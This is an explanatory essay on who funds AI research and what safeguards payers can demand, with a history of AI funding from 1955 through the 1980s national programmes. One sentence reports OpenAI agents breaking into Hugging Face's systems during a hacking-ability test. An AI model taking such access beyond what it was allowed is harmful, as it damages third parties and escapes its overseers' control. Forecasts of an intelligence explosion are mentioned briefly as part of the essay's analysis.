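# Funding and safeguarding research toward human-level AI

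## What is the move from narrow to general AI, and why does it matter who pays?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to build computer systems that do the things people use intelligence for, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. A narrow AI system does one task or a few related tasks. A general AI system, also called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would learn and reason across most of the tasks people can do. Researchers have worked toward general AI since the mid-1950s, with money from foundations, armed forces, ministries, parent companies, investors and customers. Whoever pays can set terms that affect which problems researchers take on and how long they can work on them. Through those terms, someone outside the laboratory can also ask for precautions before a system is built.

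### One model, many jobs

Protein-structure prediction is a common example of narrow AI, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, uses it as one. Such a program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as summarising a contract. There is no example of general AI that everyone accepts. The nearest candidates are large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which write software, draft letters and work on mathematics without being rebuilt for each task.

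Those jobs used to need separate programs. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999), a study of US government support for computing, mentions an expert system that deduced the structure of organic molecules, and later products for dictation, grammar checking and troubleshooting. Theorem proving had its own program as early as 1956. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. (The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved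 on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026); its rules require publication and a two-year wait.) Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He works for the company that sells Claude, and the Lean check does not show who contributed what, but a general model still did a large part of some very specialised work.

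Whether Claude counts as a general AI depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for it with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. By that standard, ChatGPT has a "jagged" profile. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as strong in reading, writing and mathematics but weak in long-term memory and speed, and adds that most experts still class such models as narrow. The researcher François Chollet argued in 2019, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, that a developer can produce skill at a task with enough training data, and that skill gained this way shows little about general reasoning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) questions the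 use of humans as the standard, because it holds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

A scale of generality is more useful to funders than a yes-or-no test for AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed a five-level scale in 2025, with the top level being a system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. A sponsor can attach a condition to a level if someone can measure it, whereas a condition attached to "AGI" invites a dispute over whether AGI has arrived.

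### How far the move has gone by late 2026

The best-known measure is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR gives models many tasks, mostly in software, rates each by how long it takes a person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had run short of tasks that the best models could not do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human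 Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks of about a working week and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the older data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

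The larger caveat is that the models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had the models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models are still improving at this task, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below the bar.

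OpenAI's internal figures provide a second measure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the company's agents (models that carry out a job step by step with little supervision) complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run and at 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data of this kind as proof that the benchmarks mislead. Faisal reports that the agents' real-world horizon at OpenAI is about 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, while extrapolation from METR's chart gives a figure 41 times as long. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the models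 improved, which may explain some of the gap, but I would not expect it to account for a factor of 41.

Researchers also disagree on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Two weeks later, OpenAI published richer data on a similar metric and found only a small increase at its own laboratory.

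Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several conflicting forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an "intelligence explosion", a loop in which AI systems build better successors at growing speed, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster with mass deaths, or of the overthrow of a government, within six months. Most people in the same circle think such extremes are a few years away, and sceptics doubt that a runaway loop will happen at all. One reason for their doubt is that recent gains came alongside huge infusions of money and computing power, which nobody can be certain will continue.

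### What a payer can ask for

Money reaches AI research in six main forms, and the usual terms differ a good deal.

| Form | What the payer can ask for | What the payer can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Work on the stated subject and an account of the results; no repayment, no ownership | Refuse the next application |
| Research contract | Named results by a date, progress reviews, often rights to use the results | Withhold further payments |
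| Corporate budget | Whatever the parent company's managers want, including a change of subject | Cut the budget |
| Equity (shares) | A share of future profits, usually votes, sometimes a board seat | Vote, or sell the shares |
| Debt | Interest and repayment on fixed dates, often a claim on assets | Declare a default if the borrower breaks the terms |
| Customer revenue | A product that works, at the agreed price | Take the business elsewhere |

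Of these, a grant puts the least pressure on a laboratory, because it doesn't have to be repaid if the project fails. Contracts can leave researchers nearly as free or bind them tightly, and the US defence research agency DARPA moved from the first kind to the second over the decades. Debt puts the most pressure on a laboratory, because interest falls due whether or not the borrower's newest model is fit to sell. A pause for safety that a grant-funded laboratory could absorb might push an indebted company toward default. Shareholders have no repayment date, but they have expectations, and a company that is selling shares must be careful about what it announces and when. Alpöge reached his proof late on 15 November and, according to the Associated Press account that Mint relays, asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to make its stock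 market debut.

### Why firms left alone spend the wrong amounts

The usual argument for foundations and governments to fund AI research, even though companies already spend heavily on it, starts from spillovers. A firm that makes a basic discovery cannot keep all of the gain, since rivals read the paper, hire the researchers or copy the product. The National Research Council gives both this and the long wait for results as reasons for public funding. IBM and AT&T started small AI programmes in the 1950s and scaled them back when it became clear that fundamental work might not yield a marketable result for more than a decade.

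Safety has a different problem, which is that part of the damage from an accident falls on people who neither made nor bought the system. Economists call this an external harm. For example, OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

A hypothetical developer illustrates both effects. It can spend $100 million on basic research worth $300 million to the whole industry, of which it would keep $75 million. It can also spend $20 million on a safety test that cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $10 billion of harm, including $500 million to the developer. The test is therefore worth $100 million to everyone combined, including $5 million to the developer.

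| Project | Cost | Value to everyone | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $100 million | $300 million | $75 million |
| Safety test | $20 million | $100 million | $5 million |

Both projects are worth doing, but a developer that considers only its own profit would do neither. A sponsor could get the developer to do the first with a little over $25 million and the second with a little over $15 million. A law that made the developer liable for more than $2 billion of the harm would also make the test pay for itself. However, liability becomes a weaker incentive as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover.

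Firms can reduce spillovers by keeping secrets, and Anthropic did so with METR's assessment. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking a finding that bears on everyone's safety, as McCandlish partly conceded.

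His second reason concerns racing. If the first developer to reach a new level of ability wins most of the customers, each developer has reason to spend on speed, but if they all double their spending, none improves its place. Some of the extra money still buys progress that customers want, but the part that only keeps a firm level with its rivals is overspending, and firms may also skip testing to save time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Firms caught in a race would want a slowdown that also binds their rivals, but supporting a voluntary slowdown is easy, so it is weak evidence of what they would do.

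Spillovers lead companies to invest too little in research and racing leads them to invest too much, and which effect is larger depends on how close the work is to a product. The 1999 case for subsidy rested on payoffs more than a decade away, so it is weak for making today's language models somewhat more capable, which investors fund eagerly, and stronger for ideas that no company can yet sell. Companies often underfund safety research because rivals can copy the methods and outsiders receive much of the benefit. They still have reason to fund some of it, since customers will pay for an agent that does not delete their files. The shortfall should be worst for research on preventing rare, very large harms to third parties.

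### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard is any rule, test, technical measure or institution meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system or from the research that produces it. It can apply to a grant, an organisation, a training run or a release.

Before awarding a grant, signing a contract or investing, a sponsor can decline a project or make funding conditional on a safety plan. Changing course is easiest at this stage, but this is also when everyone knows least about what the research will produce.

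Safeguards within an organisation, such as a charter, a board and outside testers with access to unreleased models, determine who may make decisions and who may inspect its work. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access. Mother Jones points out that such access still depends on company policy. To protect its independence, METR takes no money from AI laboratories, but one co-author of its assessment received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

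A training run is the long computation that produces a model. A developer can test the model partway through, stop the run, or guard the finished model against theft. These safeguards cover systems that the public never sees, and such systems matter more than they once did. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered them while they were already being used to build their successors.

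At release, a developer can hold a model back, limit who may use it or switch off some of its abilities. Testers have the most evidence by then, but the developer has already spent the money to build the model and its investors are waiting for a return.

Different payers can influence different points. A foundation has most of its influence when it makes the grant, shareholders and lenders have most of theirs over the organisation, and customers have most of theirs after release. Only a parent company has a direct say over the training run by default. Anyone else has to write it into the terms beforehand or get a law passed.

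## Who paid for AI research from 1955 to 1980, and why did the terms tighten?

A small grant from a private foundation paid for the meeting that launched AI as a field. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer meeting of researchers. Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who created information theory, backed the request, and the National Research Council thinks the foundation would have taken McCarthy less seriously without him. The foundation's officers were still sceptical. One of them, Robert Morison, pushed for a wider range of participants, and McCarthy and Shannon brought in Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.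 The foundation granted $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, and companies paid the researchers they sent.

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh calls "artificial intelligence" a brand that its inventors created to win this grant. The brand did not keep industry interested for long. IBM brought McCarthy into its laboratories after the workshop, but in an internal report from about 1960, its staff argued strongly against broad support for AI.

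By the summer of 1956 the US Air Force was already paying for a working program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* by using rules of thumb to choose which steps to try. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw wrote it, doing much of the work at RAND, a think tank the Air Force had set up after the Second World War, on a computer the Air Force had bought. The Air Force and Navy provided most of the money for Newell and Simon's later work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh until the early 1960s. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Minsky started with a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of his graduate students.

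These sums were small even by the standards of early computing, too small to attract the attention that larger projects did. Before 1960 the government supplied about three-quarters of the money in the computer field, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The cost estimate for one Navy-sponsored machine, MIT's Whirlwind, had reached almost $3 million by 1947, enough for nearly 400 Dartmouth workshops. By 1949 Whirlwind was taking about 65% of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics, and the office soon planned to cut Whirlwind's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000.

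### ARPA's chosen centres

That changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened its Information Processing Techniques Office under J.C.R. Licklider. He told the Pentagon that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, but he counted so many subjects as AI that researchers could work on more or less what they liked. ARPA held no formal competition for the money and asked for no specific deliverables.

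The largest early example was Project MAC, an MIT project on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. About a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, roughly $770,000, went to AI with few set objectives. That was about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded a laboratory there, and in 1965 ARPA raised Stanford's allocation to buy better computers and start five large team projects. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation, set up an AI centre in 1966 and built a mobile robot called Shakey. MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie formed a top tier. A second tier, which included Columbia, Rutgers and the University of Texas, received less.

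Newell wrote in 1984 that nobody in the field had imagined support on this scale. The National Research Council credits this funding with turning AI into a discipline, because the centres trained the people who later staffed other universities and companies. Researchers could also follow an idea from one problem to the next. To build Shakey, for instance, they had to do basic work on planning, language and vision, some of which outlasted the robot.

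ARPA was also very close to the researchers it funded. Licklider had taught at MIT before joining ARPA. He funded MIT generously, went back there to run Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA for a second term. Haigh concedes in Communications of the ACM that this looks bad by modern standards, but points out that the same funding habits produced the internet, computer graphics and time-sharing.

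He also explains that AI depended so heavily on its patron because the work took place in a handful of laboratories, needed expensive computers, and had produced nothing that a company could obviously sell. To keep the money coming, researchers had to persuade ARPA that a spectacular success was near. Simon declared in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations within "much less than 25 years". The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later described how researchers who had promised too much in one proposal felt that they could not promise less in the next, so they promised more.

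### How the terms changed

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. Military and intelligence agencies had paid for it in the hope of reading Russian documents quickly. In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to assess progress for the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. The committee reported in 1966 that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did. It still recommended research on computational linguistics and on tools to help human translators, but American funding for machine translation largely ended.

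ALPAC compared machine translation programs with human translators. That is a sensible test for a sponsor who needs documents translated this year, but a poor test of research, because a method can do worse than human translators for decades and then overtake them, as machine translation has since done for many everyday purposes.

ARPA's terms began to tighten when Lawrence Roberts, who took over its information-processing office in 1969, made AI a formal programme with its own subprogrammes and budget line. Until then, much of the money for AI had been part of larger projects such as MAC. Once AI had its own budget line, officials had to justify it to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress, so they asked the laboratories for interim reports and tangible results.

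Congress tightened the terms further in November 1969. The Mansfield Amendment, part of the defence authorisation act for 1970, restricted the Defense Department to basic research with "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. (Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973.) Its supporters were worried about the military's hold on university science during the Vietnam War. They were not targeting AI, but in that field the amendment worked against their aim, because the military remained the main sponsor and researchers now had to show how their work served it. Some basic computing programmes did move to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The amendment is an early case of a legislature changing the terms of AI research for every military-funded laboratory, though it had nothing to do with preventing harm from AI.

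### Speech Understanding Research

The best-documented trial of the new style was in speech recognition. In the 1950s, Bell Laboratories had built machines that recognised single spoken digits. In 1971 Roberts started Speech Understanding Research, a programme to build a system that could follow continuous speech, at $3 million a year for five years, and he intended to fund five more. He went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Pierce, who had also led ALPAC. According to Roberts, Pierce said no one could make a computer understand human speech.

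Roberts wanted a system with a vocabulary of 10,000 words that would work for any speaker. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, proposed a system limited to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon University (the former Carnegie Institute of Technology), SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

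Five years later, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one. SRI and System Development Corporation had built another together, but nobody tested it. HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but this is uncertain because no one had worked out the details of the test when the programme began.

Those details mattered because vocabulary size is only part of what makes speech hard to recognise. With a 1,000-word vocabulary, a program has to choose among all 1,000 words at each point if any word can follow any other, but among only ten if the permitted sentences allow only ten there. HARPY's developers had built in a great deal of information about which sentences a user might say. A sponsor could reasonably see that as good engineering or as a way around the problem, and the 1,000-word target did not settle which.

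Some researchers and DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the five-year follow-on. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". The computer scientist Mark Stefik blamed the practice of setting short-term milestones in a young field. If Licklider was right, though, the milestones were not the cause. The researchers met them, but DARPA stopped paying because it wanted something else, which would give any laboratory reason to doubt the next set of targets.

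The most valuable result came from two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, who had moved from Rockefeller University to Carnegie Mellon because they needed computing power and experts in speech. Most groups in the programme tried to give their systems rules of English and knowledge of what the speaker might be trying to say, but the Bakers used statistics. Their program, DRAGON, relied on hidden Markov models, which treat the spoken words as a hidden sequence that must be inferred from the sounds. For each candidate sequence, DRAGON combined the probability that one word would follow another with the probability that those words would produce the recorded sounds, and it picked the likeliest sequence. It contained no grammar, which put it well outside the mainstream of AI at Carnegie Mellon, but it soon began to outperform its competitors. Its successor was HARPY.

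Turning this into a mass-market product took another two decades. The Bakers joined IBM in 1975, where their 1,000-word system needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They moved to an Exxon subsidiary in 1979, and when Exxon left the business they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986. In July 1997 Dragon released a dictation program for ordinary computers. Its vocabulary was 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had asked for. IBM released its own program a month later, and the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

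No single sponsor funded the work from beginning to end. It began because Roberts had spread his money over several groups, one of which had room for two students with an unpopular idea. It survived because IBM, Exxon and then DARPA again funded it at different times. The National Research Council concludes that sponsors should support competing approaches, including some from outside the mainstream, because nobody could have predicted which would succeed.

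DARPA applied what it had learned about testing when it returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, as part of its Strategic Computing programme. Its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods beforehand. Every year the participants ran their systems on the same material, and good techniques spread quickly between groups and into products. But a group that scores badly on a shared test has a strong incentive to copy the leader, and critics think DARPA's evaluations narrowed the range of methods. A sponsor can agree on the test before paying and still protect variety by reserving part of the budget for groups that will do badly on it for some years.

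### The Lighthill report in Britain

British AI researchers had fewer possible funders. The Science Research Council was the main source of money for university science. The two main AI groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh wanted the American computer that most researchers in the US used, and applications for AI grants were increasing. In 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill about an independent review. Lighthill was a celebrated applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI. He finished the review in July 1972. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found the bill in Lighthill's papers, which was for 39 days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40.

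The review was less independent than it appeared. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and mentions the council's concerns about cost. Haigh writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Agar also suggests that Lighthill could have reached his conclusions without pressure from the council, because he believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Both explanations could be true, since a council that picks a reviewer with known views has little need to dictate his conclusions.

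In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between them, which he identified with building robots, meaning devices that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. He argued that A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, though also disappointments, and that A belonged with engineering and C with biology and psychology. He thought AI was a single subject only if category B was worth doing, and he considered its results poor and the reasons for pursuing it weak.

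Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. When a program plans by trying out sequences of steps, the number of possible sequences multiplies with each added step. With ten choices at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. Programs that worked on toy problems would therefore stall on real ones unless someone supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, which would limit them to that subject. Lighthill did praise one recent program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which carried on a conversation in English about a small world of toy blocks, but he cautioned against generalising from a single success.

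His advice amounted to funding the narrow applications and the brain science but not the work meant to bridge them, which was the part of the field closest to general AI.

The council published the survey in 1973 with four replies, in what is now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Not all of the replies defended AI. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill and said he therefore had less to say than Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist whose ten-page commentary was the longest of the four. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted that AI was justified mainly by what it could reveal about human thought. He objected only that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. He thought psychologists had to state their theories of thinking precisely to write them as programs, and that anyone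 could then test a theory by running its program.

Michie, whose laboratory had the most to lose, objected to nearly everything. He complained into the 1980s that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty and had not consulted enough AI experts, especially abroad. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with Lighthill's acknowledgements, which list McCarthy, Minsky, Winograd and Nils Nilsson of SRI. Michie was also already familiar with this way of dividing the field. Agar points out that in an earlier report for the same council, Michie had drawn AI as a dumbbell, with computer science at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them.

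American researchers protested as well. Nilsson and ten colleagues wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* appeared the following year. McCarthy wrote that if the three categories were taken seriously, most AI researchers lost "intellectual contact" with Lighthill at once, because they were studying intelligence itself, which none of them covered. He also debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London. McCarthy later recalled pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence, a problem in Lighthill's own field, for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence.

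Research continued in Britain, but the academic establishment and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. No one attempted another major programme until after a review meeting in September 1982. A month after the meeting, Needham, who had sided with Lighthill in 1973, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill maintained that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by sidelining Michie. He was not a neutral judge, but his remark suggests that the dispute had been about Michie and his laboratory as well as about AI.

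### Did the money collapse?

Roberts's budget line and the Mansfield Amendment had tightened the terms of American AI funding more than three years before Lighthill's report appeared. The usual account is that the report influenced American funders too, and that funding for AI collapsed from about 1974 to 1980. There is some evidence for the report's influence. The Defense Department set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI work, and the panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its findings informed George Heilmeier, who later became DARPA's director. The sociologist James Fleck wrote that the two reviews pushed the agency toward research with a military mission. Saul Amarel, a leading American AI researcher, said of Lighthill's report that "it didn't affect this country", and the earlier tightening supports him on the main point.

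The evidence that funding also fell is weaker. The National Research Council found that DARPA's money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, while demands for reports and results grew. Its annual federal totals start only in 1984, so this is a judgment about the 1970s that yearly figures don't support. Moravec, however, told the writer Daniel Crevier that he remembered people at DARPA talking of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. Both accounts could be true, because the losses were uneven. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI badly, and dropped the speech programme.

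By Haigh's count, membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Joining a society is cheap, so these figures measure interest rather than funding, but they rule out a general exodus from the field. Haigh argues that the squeeze fell mainly on a few elite laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

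Steady funding could still have felt like a cut, because US consumer prices roughly doubled during the 1970s. If SIGART is any guide, the number of people interested in a share of the money also nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978.

How badly a line of research suffered also depended on whether it had other sponsors who judged it independently. Speech recognition survived DARPA's departure because IBM had its own reasons to continue. Machine translation had several government sponsors, but they relied on the same committee and lost confidence in it at the same time. In Britain, one council could change the prospects of the whole field after a single review.

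Researchers first used the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel during the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, by analogy with nuclear winter. They were warning about the boom then under way, fearing that pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, then to sponsors, and finally end serious research. Other writers afterwards applied the phrase to the 1970s. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh reserves it for the two-decade slump that followed the 1980s boom.

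## What did the large national programmes of the 1980s achieve?

Three governments helped pay for the boom that worried the researchers on that 1984 panel. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Britain announced the Alvey programme in April 1983, and DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing six months later. The British and American programmes were partly a response to Japan.

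| | Fifth Generation (Japan) | Alvey (Britain) | Strategic Computing (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A new kind of computer that reasons over stored knowledge | Technology that British firms could turn into products | Machine intelligence, shown in three military uses |
| Budget | ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) | £350 million, of which about £200 million was public | $1 billion planned, and almost exactly that in DARPA's accounts |
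| Management | One central institute, with a new plan for each of three stages | A small directorate; firms paid half the cost of their own research | DARPA, under at least eight successive schemes |
| Result | A working parallel computer, but almost no economic effect by 1992 | Trained staff and closer ties between firms and universities | Planning software, speech recognition and parallel computers, but no intelligent machine |
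| Evaluation | Reports by computer scientists and a later academic study | An official evaluation and a government audit | No full official review; a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding |

### Japan's bet on logic

Japanese computer makers lent engineers to a new institute, ICOT, which ran the project. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the institute's choice of logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts ("Ann is Bob's mother") and rules ("the mother of a parent is a grandmother"), and the computer answers questions by searching for a proof. Many branches of this search can run at the same time, so ICOT also set out to build computers with many processors working in parallel.

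The Fifth Generation project's budget was smaller than the alarm abroad suggested. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a budget of ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million at ¥130 to the dollar) and a staff of around 100 young engineers. ICOT planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and the size of the budget depended on results. By 1992 it had a parallel system with about 1,000 processors in total, with its own programming language and operating system. Test programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. ICOT tried the system on legal reasoning and genetic data, among other things.

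The computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, from June 1992, calls the project "an outstanding success" on technical grounds. Bibel thought it would have to be called "a total failure" if judged by its economic impact, which was then probably close to zero, but he considered that the wrong test for basic research and expected large effects later. He had shared the project leader's belief in logic since 1979 and had given an invited lecture at the project's first conference, so his admission about the economics is more informative than his praise.

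Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, also reject the commercial test. They hold that the project, which they say ended in March 1995, was always meant as basic research for the international community and never as a way to make Japanese industry more competitive. That position is convenient for a project that had no commercial success, especially one sponsored by a ministry of trade and industry. If it is right, though, Britain and the US misread the project they were responding to. Philip Treleaven, another evaluator, valued the planning most, though a government could get that benefit for far less than ¥54 billion. His *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* praises the organisers for gathering the country's leading experts, collecting information from around the world, building a consensus and passing the plan to industry.

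### Britain's half-price research

Alvey was a programme for the whole information technology industry, and AI was only part of it. It covered chips, software engineering, human-computer interfaces, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", the official term for AI work. Lord Trefgarne told the House of Lords on 28 April 1983 that the research would cost about £350 million over five years (Hansard, 1983). The government would pay for all of the £50 million of research done by universities and half of the £300 million done by companies. That came to about £200 million of public money, three-quarters of it for companies. The departments concerned had to find the money within their existing budgets.

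The committee that designed the programme had wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. The government refused because it thought a company risking only a tenth of the cost might do research for its own sake and lose interest in selling the result. The refusal saved the state about £34 million. Lord Avebury objected that companies also had to share know-how with their partners and license their results to others. Such sharing adds to the spillovers that already put firms off basic research, so the 50% rule was better suited to work close to a product than to basic research.

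Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asks why a government that preached disengagement from the market was subsidising one of the fastest-growing parts of British industry. Ministers justified the subsidy by pointing to Japan. But when Avebury asked how much Japan was spending, Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, and said only that the sum was "fairly substantial".

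Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, later concluded that paying for research and development is not enough to create a high-technology industry. His *Look Back in Alvey* concedes that the programme apparently had less effect than it could have had, but credits it with better collaboration between industry and universities and a pool of skilled technologists. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reports that a committee planning a successor asked for $800 million for research and $700 million for applications, which suggests that it also thought funding research was not enough.

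Britain also examined its programme more formally than the US did. The National Audit Office audited its value for money in *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988), and the trade department and the research council commissioned *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), by Guy and several colleagues.

### Three demonstrators for the Pentagon

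Strategic Computing was the only one of the three programmes to make machine intelligence its declared goal. In its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA promised the country "a broad line of machine intelligence technology" and demonstrations of its use. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the fullest account of what followed. DARPA commissioned the history, argued with them over who would control its conclusions, and withdrew its funding before they had finished, so they are unlikely to have whitewashed the programme.

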